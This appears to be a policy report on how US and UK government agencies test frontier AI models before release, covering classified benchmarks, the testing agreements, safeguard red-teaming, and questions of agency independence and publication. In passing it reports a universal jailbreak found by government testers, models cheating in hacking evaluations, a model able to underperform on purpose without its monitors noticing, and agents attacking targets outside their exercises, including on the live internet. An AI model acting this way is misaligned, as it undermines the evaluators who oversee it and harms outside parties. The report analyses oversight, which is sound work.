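Nolan wrote that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Attending a briefing is weak evidence that a developer is taking part, and the developer's own release documents are a better source.

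The clearest such statements predate the framework. OpenAI wrote when it previewed its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. Both companies were evidently cooperating with some kind of review that summer, but officials had not yet settled the framework's terms, so the companies cannot have been following them. The practical difference may be small, since Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way.

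OpenAI has also promised to give the government early access to its frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to Allow US Government Early Access to Frontier Models*. In September, after the framework was complete, the company released GPT-6 Astra in phases (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A phased release fits the order, which gives the government access first and trusted partners second, but it does not by itself show that OpenAI used the framework, because developers also release models in phases to manage demand or watch for faults.

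### The case for secrecy, and the NSA's two jobs

The security case for a classified benchmark is fairly strong. A good test of hacking ability consists of hard hacking problems, and publishing them would give attackers practice material and show them what the government considers dangerous. Models also learn tests that circulate widely, which makes the scores less informative. And if the threshold were public, a developer could avoid the label by aiming just below it.

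These reasons apply much less to the framework, which sets out confidentiality terms and procedures and is not classified by the order. The White House official who spoke to Axios did not claim that it was classified, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini reported. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the framework is a rulebook for protecting the public and that it cannot work if only tech companies know what is in it.

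*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by Mingyan Liu, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, contains the most developed criticism of the benchmark. Liu read the order as having the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. She argued that because nobody outside the process can validate the results, no one with the right expertise can catch errors.

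The FDA also both sets the standard for drugs and decides whether each drug meets it, but its standard is public, and a company can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA's threshold is secret, and by its own terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that thought the NSA had mislabeled its model would therefore have little basis for challenging the decision.

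Liu proposed using federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These institutes, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. She conceded that another assessor would add time and cost.

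The proposal would let experts check the benchmark without making it public, which addresses most of the security argument for secrecy. It does less to make the assessors independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them. An institute that relies on the department for contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong.

Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", and she is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under civilian leadership. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the administration how it decides that a model threatens national security, which agencies make that decision and what a company can do to contest it, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’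 governance*.

### The dispute over trusted partners

Trusted partners are included for defensive reasons. A power company that gets a strong hacking model before criminals do can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Early access is also commercially valuable, and the order gives no criteria for who should have it. Ropes & Gray warned that this could create a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models before their competitors. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of this administration, argued that under secret rules an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. The example is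 hypothetical, but nothing in the published text would prevent it.

It is also unclear who chooses the partners. PYMNTS summarized the order as allowing the government to choose them, but under the order's wording, developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select" them. In the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It sounds as if OpenAI, rather than the government, drew up the list, although officials may have had a say that OpenAI did not mention. Axios could not establish whether allied governments qualify as partners, and Britain did not respond to its questions.

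Liu's remedy is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organization does. This seems easier to adopt than her plan for outside assessors. Publishing a list of qualifications would reveal nothing about the benchmark, and a small utility or a rival developer could cite the list if the government turned it down.

### What letterheads and secrecy can prove

The government's name on a standard doesn't prove that the government wrote it. The president signed the order, but it required the agencies to design the framework with developers, and three of the companies it would cover edited the draft. Companies can also shape a standard before officials start drafting. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week as the order. Trump's signature on the September 2026 accord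 with six AI companies also doesn't show who drafted its commitments.

Secrecy makes it harder to check who wrote the rules, but it does not prove that the industry did. The benchmark is the most secret part of the scheme, yet the order gives the industry its smallest role there. Classification can keep a test from the companies as well as from the public. An outsider who cannot see the drafts should therefore be less confident either way.

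Better evidence is who was assigned to draft each standard, who could comment, and what changed between versions. By these criteria, the benchmark and threshold score 2 on this report's scale, because public bodies write them and at most consult the industry. The framework probably scores 1, since the agencies had to design it with developers, but 2 would be fairer if officials rejected most of the companies' edits. The White House could settle the framework's score by publishing the July draft alongside the final text, which would not require releasing any test questions.

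## Who does the testing, and with what access

The NSA's classified benchmark, like every other government test before release, requires a model that only the developer can supply. The answer to the second of the six questions, who checks, therefore depends both on whose staff run the tests and on what the company lets them work with.

The engineers and scientists at UK AISI and its American counterpart (still named CAISI when it did most of the work below) are public employees. They choose or write the tasks, run the models and write up the results. The developers also test their own models.

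### What the agreements cover

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing before release, further assessment after it, and research. According to NIST, the center had by then renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST listed "driving voluntary product improvements" as one of the purposes. A company that volunteers a model for testing has therefore not promised to act on the findings.

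The center's count of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret. It seems to include both pre-release tests and post-release assessments, and NIST did not break it down by company or type, or say how many of the models were unreleased.

Britain's agreements have expanded from testing to joint research. Google DeepMind has let UK AISI test its most capable models since the institute opened in November 2023. In December 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced an agreement for the company to also share data and ideas with the institute and publish joint reports with it. The research covers ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, harm models can do to users' well-being while following instructions correctly, and AI's effects on the labor market. The announcement mentions no duty to hand over any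 particular model by any particular date.

Microsoft announced agreements with the American and British governments in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the joint work will test its frontier models and assess their safeguards. The American work includes looking for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse the models, and building shared datasets, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The British work covers dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. It also includes research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, according to UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*.

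### From handover to retest

Once the two sides have agreed on a test, the developer often gives CAISI a version of the model that the public will never get, with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards hide ability, because a model that refuses a question about a pathogen scores zero whether or not it could have answered. The testers also need the protected version to find out whether the safeguards work. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company has supplied the whole range, from completely unprotected models to ones with full safeguards.

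The American agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that CAISI convenes.

The testers usually have little time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by UK AISI in October 2024, describes a pilot scheme with three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, a standard test with more manual work follows and takes another one to two weeks. The deepest level includes attacks by outside experts and sometimes experiments that measure how much a model helps human volunteers, and it can take several weeks. Testing a model at all three levels would probably take longer than the 30 days that the June 2026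 order allows.

In that time, the testers must also check that a low score reflects the model and not a faulty test. For their joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first tried their tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand. They adjusted the instructions and software, ran the full set, worked on the remaining faults and ran everything again. In many tasks the model acted as an agent, issuing a command on an isolated computer, receiving the output and choosing its next command, until it succeeded or ran out of steps. The institutes spent much less per task than a human expert would have cost, and they warned that this might understate what the model could do.

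The developer then gets the findings. A test of the model's abilities may end there. If the testers have found a weakness in the safeguards, the developer repairs it and the agency attacks the new version, sometimes over several months. Only the developer can make the repair, because it controls the model and the filters around it.

### The joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024

OpenAI's o1 is far less capable than current models, but its evaluation is a useful example because the two institutes published so much of it. They ran separate tests during a limited period before the model's release on 5 December 2024. They compared o1 with two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the NSA and CISA helped the American institute with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes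 of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges, non-expert level | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges, apprentice level | UK | 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
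| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking tests, a model got credit for a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The machine-learning score is an average, where 100 percent equals the best improvement humans had made. NIST's web summary lists o1 at 36 percent at the apprentice level, but the table uses the 46 percent from the technical report.

o1 came out clearly ahead only in the American hacking test. Its ten-point lead there amounts to four challenges, and the institutes' formula gives a standard error of about eight points. But o1 solved everything that the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did, so it probably did have a small advantage. In biology the American institute found o1 about as good as the best of the other models. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

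The institutes tested an early version of o1, which lacked some of the planned safeguards and had trouble using software tools. They warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any model was safe or appropriate for release. OpenAI received the findings before it released o1, and the public got them about two weeks after the release. NIST's summary does not mention OpenAI changing anything as a result. The measurements were useful, but the two governments did not decide whether the model passed.

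### Safeguard testing at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

Tests of safeguards have had more visible effects. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of such work on 12 September 2025.

That July, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center had early access and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two new security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its staff, who included specialists in both conventional security and AI agents, then got a complete attack to work about half the time. OpenAI fixed the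 flaws within one business day.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its staff attacked the safeguards against biological misuse, using OpenAI's policies to define misuse. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without certain guardrails, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off individual protections, including the system that bans accounts, so the testers could examine one part at a time.

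The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its filters. After each round, UK AISI attacked again. Toward the end, it could still find ways past the whole system, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alerts. OpenAI would likely have noticed a real attacker who did this and eventually banned the account.

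Anthropic gave both agencies several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. The agencies tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They also received design documents, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from the filters. The teams were in touch every day at critical stages. Government testers found several ways to get harmful requests past the filters, including a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for many different requests. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of weakness.

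These accounts are fairly good evidence that government testers find things developers have missed. OpenAI had also put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. The accounts are weaker evidence of how companies treat unwelcome findings, because the companies wrote them and chose what to include. OpenAI did not report how many of the weaknesses, if any, it had left open. The agencies added little. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mainly refer readers to the companies' posts, though UK AISI did confirm that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

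### UK AISI's tests of Mythos and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public. The institute used short challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and "cyber ranges", which simulate an attack on a whole network. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

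The model did not complete a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute's staff also could not say from the first result whether the model would get into a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

The findings were soon out of date. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the corporate range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest range the institute had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Once every leading model passes a test, the institute can no longer use it to tell which of them is more dangerous, so it has to keep building new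 ones.

UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, shows more clearly why an outside tester is useful. OpenAI wrote in the overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

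Before the release, UK AISI had given Astra simulated hacking tests and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). (A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software or services the victim relies on.) AISI ran the tests without the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt on its own.

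The two findings are compatible, because a model can behave better in everyday coding and worse in a hacking exercise, and OpenAI's customers get the model with its filters on. But someone who had read only the company's overview would probably have expected the opposite of what the institute found. The institute published its finding on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release.

Testing models without their safeguards is also risky. During a hacking challenge in July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some, both in configurations that the companies do not sell. The institute disclosed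 the incident itself, and on 1 October it reported on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Developers have had similar accidents in their own tests, so the incident is not a reason to leave testing to them, but an agency that asks for unprotected models has to be able to contain them.

### A safeguard built with the nuclear agency

In most of this work, the company builds the safeguard and the agency attacks it. But the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build its filter for questions about nuclear weapons.

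NNSA staff first tested Claude models for a year in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories.

Neither side could show the other everything, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used artificial conversations instead. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts from examples the NNSA had supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic made adjustments and repeated the process.

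Anthropic reported that in the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In real use almost all conversations are harmless, so the rate of false alarms matters much more than it did in the test. If the test had 300 prompts, about 80 of them harmless, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred would still have had a 45 percent chance of producing no false alarms.

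Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of its real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

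In an unusual division of labor, the NNSA supplied the knowledge of what is dangerous, which a private company could hardly have gathered lawfully on its own, and Anthropic built and operates the tool. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but each company can decide whether to use it. The NNSA is also a less detached judge of this safeguard because it helped design it and so has a reason to want it to work.

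### What government testers can and cannot see

Government testers' main advantage over a company's own team is that they can use intelligence about real attackers and classified knowledge of weapons, which the company's staff would mostly not be allowed to see. They can also work with several rival companies at once. UK AISI has attacked the internal monitoring systems of frontier AI companies, according to a July 2026 entry in AISI's list of its work, and OpenAI would probably not let Anthropic do that. Developers already hire outside specialists for many of the other skills involved.

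The testers' findings can reach people who would never see a company's internal report. The UK government says the institute's findings inform its dealings with national security partners and other countries, as well as with the companies.

Developers have much information that the agencies lack. They know how the model behaves with millions of users and how their own employees use it before release. OpenAI could compare its models on internal coding tasks because it has the records. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* lists training data among what government researchers received in 2025, but neither company mentioned it in its own account. An agency may also test something other than the finished product, as happened with o1.

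Deeper access, by contrast, can make a system look more vulnerable than it is. OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI had information and tools that real attackers would lack, so some of the failures it found would be much harder for an outsider to discover. This is a fair point about any single weakness, but it is less reassuring when a determined attacker has more than a few weeks.

Some model behavior can be hidden from both the agencies and the developers. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed, could deliberately underperform in a test without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had no evidence that the model does this unprompted, but a low score is less reassuring than it was when models could not do this.

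The testing agreements score 1 on this report's scale for who does the checking, because the company and a public body each do part of it. The government's own tests alone would score 2, but the agencies examine only a few dangers for a few weeks, and the public depends on the developer's checks for everything else.

### Testing by consent

An agency does not need anyone's permission to test a model with open weights. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. The agencies can test such a model for as long as they like, but their findings come too late to prevent its release.

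Testing a closed model requires the developer's agreement, but that may not be enough. Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also circulated the draft framework for the June 2026 order. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

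Anthropic appeared to comply with the request. It had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as available only to a group of American organizations, and said it was working with the government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the models the two companies had launched on 22 September, and counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute could still test released models as any customer could, but without the special versions and internal documents that had made its earlier work productive.

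As far as the reports show, this was a request, not an order. But Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously, because earlier in the year the government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The request concerned who tested first, so in principle it did not rule out British testing. UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April and GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is consistent with a policy of American review followed by British review. But a release date leaves little time for two reviews in a row, so the second tester may get only a few days, or none.

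The White House has since reversed its position, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed the story, American developers may again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The OpenAI models that Kovacs wrote about in December were already public by then, so the institute's results for them do not show whether it is again getting models before release.

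## Whether the testing agency is independent, and whether it publishes

Governments can threaten a testing agency's independence, though people who worry about it usually have the companies in mind. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI, it put the British testers under pressure from a foreign government. Politicians and companies can both steer an agency unnoticed if outsiders never see the results. The third of the six questions, who directs the checker, is therefore hard to answer without the fourth, who learns the result.

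### Capture theory and its remedies

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the best-known statement of capture theory and argues that industries commonly obtain regulation for their own benefit. A favorable rule is worth a great deal to each of a few companies and costs each member of the public very little, so the companies lobby and the public does not. Stigler found, for instance, that in the 1930s American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railroads had more to fear from trucking.

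Industry can capture an agency without bribes if officials hope for jobs in the industry, or came from it and share its outlook. Officials may also depend on the industry for information that nobody else has. This is probably the main danger in AI testing, since the developers own the models and know them best.

A decision that pleases an industry may still be right, though critics often infer capture from any such decision. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), under which anyone alleging capture should show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

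Ayres and Braithwaite saw a difficulty with the usual remedies for capture, such as rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion. Inspectors and companies learn to cooperate by dealing with each other repeatedly, but the same familiarity makes capture easier, so rotating inspectors would reduce both cooperation and capture. UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 illustrates the problem. Their weekly meetings got many weaknesses fixed, but such meetings are also how testers come to see things the developer's way.

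Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy, which they called tripartism, brings in a public-interest group as a third party. In workplace safety, this might be a union. The group would get all the information the agency has, take part in negotiations between the agency and the company, and have the same right as the agency to take the company to court. If an official was too lenient with a company, the group would know enough to notice. The company could try to capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

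No outside group appears to have these rights in either country's testing agreements. The right to sue would be of little use where no statute sets duties to enforce. Sharing all the information would be risky, because a tester's files may contain a working method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot. A few experts from outside groups could get security clearances and read the files without copying them. They could not tell their own members what they had read, which would weaken the proposal, but they could object if a published summary was misleading.

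Capture theory is less useful for analyzing the influence of politicians, since voters elect them partly to set public agencies' priorities and budgets. Their influence does harm when they also dictate an agency's findings or decide who may see them. Many democracies apply this limit to official statistics, where ministers fund the statistics office but may not change the unemployment figure it reports.

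An outsider can check who funds a testing agency, where its staff worked before and where they go next, what other duties it has, whom it reports to, and what it publishes.

### Money

The American center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and the British institute's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of very roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, so the institute's £360 million would last five or six years at that rate.

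All of this is public money, so neither agency depends on fees from the companies it tests. But an agency that cannot afford to build its own tools or repeat an expensive test has to rely more on what the developer tells it.

The center needs a new appropriation every year, so it depends on political support. OpenAI called for a stronger center in early June 2026, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company might be trying to win favor with the agency that tests its models. It may also find the tests useful, or prefer one federal tester to several state ones.

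Congress has considered larger sums. According to Transformer, House members amended the AI Security and Innovation Act to raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling then allowed. A discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million, more than the British institute appears to spend.

### Staff and their former employers

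Both agencies hire from the companies they test. UK AISI's staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. The American center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer described the center's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. UK AISI has more than three times as many people, which suggests that the center has about 30.

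Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined the institute, which removed a plain conflict of interest. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale probably cost him a great deal. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right.

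Conflicts of interest over a person's next job are harder to prevent. Some of the institute's staff call their time there a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. A tester who may later apply to Anthropic has some reason not to annoy it. But a reputation for finding flaws is also a good qualification for a job there, so the incentive is weaker than it would be for an inspector whose job prospects depended only on the company's goodwill. A ban on moving between the agencies and the companies would remove the incentive, but might leave the agencies short of qualified people.

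### Two jobs in one office

The American center promotes the country's AI industry in other ways besides serving as its point of contact in government and opposing foreign regulation. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas. The first was supporting the "diffusion and adoption of AI" throughout the American economy, and the second was shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI. Securing American AI came fourth. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, he promised that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". NIST also lists helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards among the center's tasks.

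For an official who has to do both jobs, a bad test result for an American model may make the second one harder. No published evidence shows that anyone at the center has softened a finding. Combining the roles may also have a practical benefit, because companies volunteer their models and may do so more readily for an office that also helps them deal with the rest of the government.

Transformer reported that some members of Congress had discussed moving the center out of NIST, or out of the Commerce Department altogether, because the department's main mission is economic growth. One option was the Energy Department, which has national security expertise but also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

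UK AISI has a milder version of the same problem. It belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the technology industry. But the institute focuses on finding dangers, and its staff are not also responsible for persuading other countries to buy British models.

### Directors and chain of command

The American center had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days. Transformer wrote that the White House removed him and that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. But the Daily Signal withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the center (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), so at that point he may have lost only the directorship.

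His successor, Chris Fall, praised "independent, rigorous measurement science" when the center announced its agreements in May. He resigned in July after about three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The center still had no permanent director in November.

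Accounts of Fall's departure conflict. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Lutnick about it on 13 August. Khanna (2026) began by saying that Fall had resigned, but in his questions he cited public reports that the White House had ousted both directors.

The center's head formally answers to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, but White House officials seem to have shared control for most of 2026. Reuters, relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, wrote that Lutnick had invited two officials six months earlier to co-manage the center: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters also wrote that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

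The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November, citing two former government officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the three officials had moved by then. The reports are consistent about who was gaining control, and if Lutnick did issue his invitation in April, the autumn changes extended an existing arrangement.

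Critics told the Associated Press that the change could politicize decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

Defending the administration, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. Other people told the Associated Press that being close to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding.

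The argument about prominence has some support. According to Transformer, the center tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the government blocked foreign access to them, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on that decision. Officials and business leaders with access to the president had much more influence. If the center's experts worked for those officials, they might at least get to brief them before a decision.

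The evidence for the argument about funding is weaker. The center's allocation was still $10 million in November, though Congress controls that figure and six months is a short trial. Prominence also has a drawback if the officials who listen to the center can tell it what to withhold.

UK AISI is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser too. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, used to be a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He was still interim director eight months later, so the institute, like its American counterpart, has lacked a permanent head. Leung can take the institute's findings directly to the prime minister, and Transformer judged that the institute has more influence across its government than the American center does. Because the institute is part of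 a ministry, a minister could probably also tell it to stay silent. The difference so far is that the officials who co-manage the American center have reportedly told it to stop publishing reports.

### What the American center stopped publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the June 2026 order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the report. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was to continue its evaluations and share them within the government. A month earlier, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation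 a section of its website on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June and only copied Lutnick, so he seems to have known who was making the decision. Budd (2026) asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Khanna wrote in August to ask for the specific justification for blocking the reports. Budd's letter came seven weeks before Khanna's, though the Associated Press dated Congress's questions to August.

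The Associated Press also wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad, because NIST lists several later releases from the center. It published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July, and later one of its successor, GLM-5.3. It also released guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. On 24 November it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which gives guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. The public can comment until 22 February 2027.

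The list includes no assessment of an American model. Since the halt, American models have appeared in the center's reports mainly as a standard of comparison. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's overall abilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the Chinese model completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A reader might also want to know which American model could nearly complete the attack, and what its developer had done about it.

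This imbalance predates the halt. The center published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, while most of its work on unreleased American models stayed private. The detailed report on OpenAI's o1 dates from the Biden administration. This makes it hard to tell which reports the halt suppressed, and the halt may have had less practical effect than the headlines suggested.

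There are fair reasons to treat the two groups differently. Anyone can download and test an open Chinese model, so a report on it doesn't reveal a company's secrets. A report on an unreleased American model might reveal trade secrets or show attackers what will soon be possible. But UK AISI published its results for Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and nobody has shown any harm from this. An agency could also publish scores without the methods.

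Khanna also complained in his letter that the center's latest reports on Chinese models left out findings on how far the models repeat Communist Party talking points and censorship. The administration had told the center in its AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". It is hard to see how leaving them out would protect American companies or keep dangerous knowledge from attackers, so the reason may be political or diplomatic, or just a shortage of staff.

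### What UK AISI publishes

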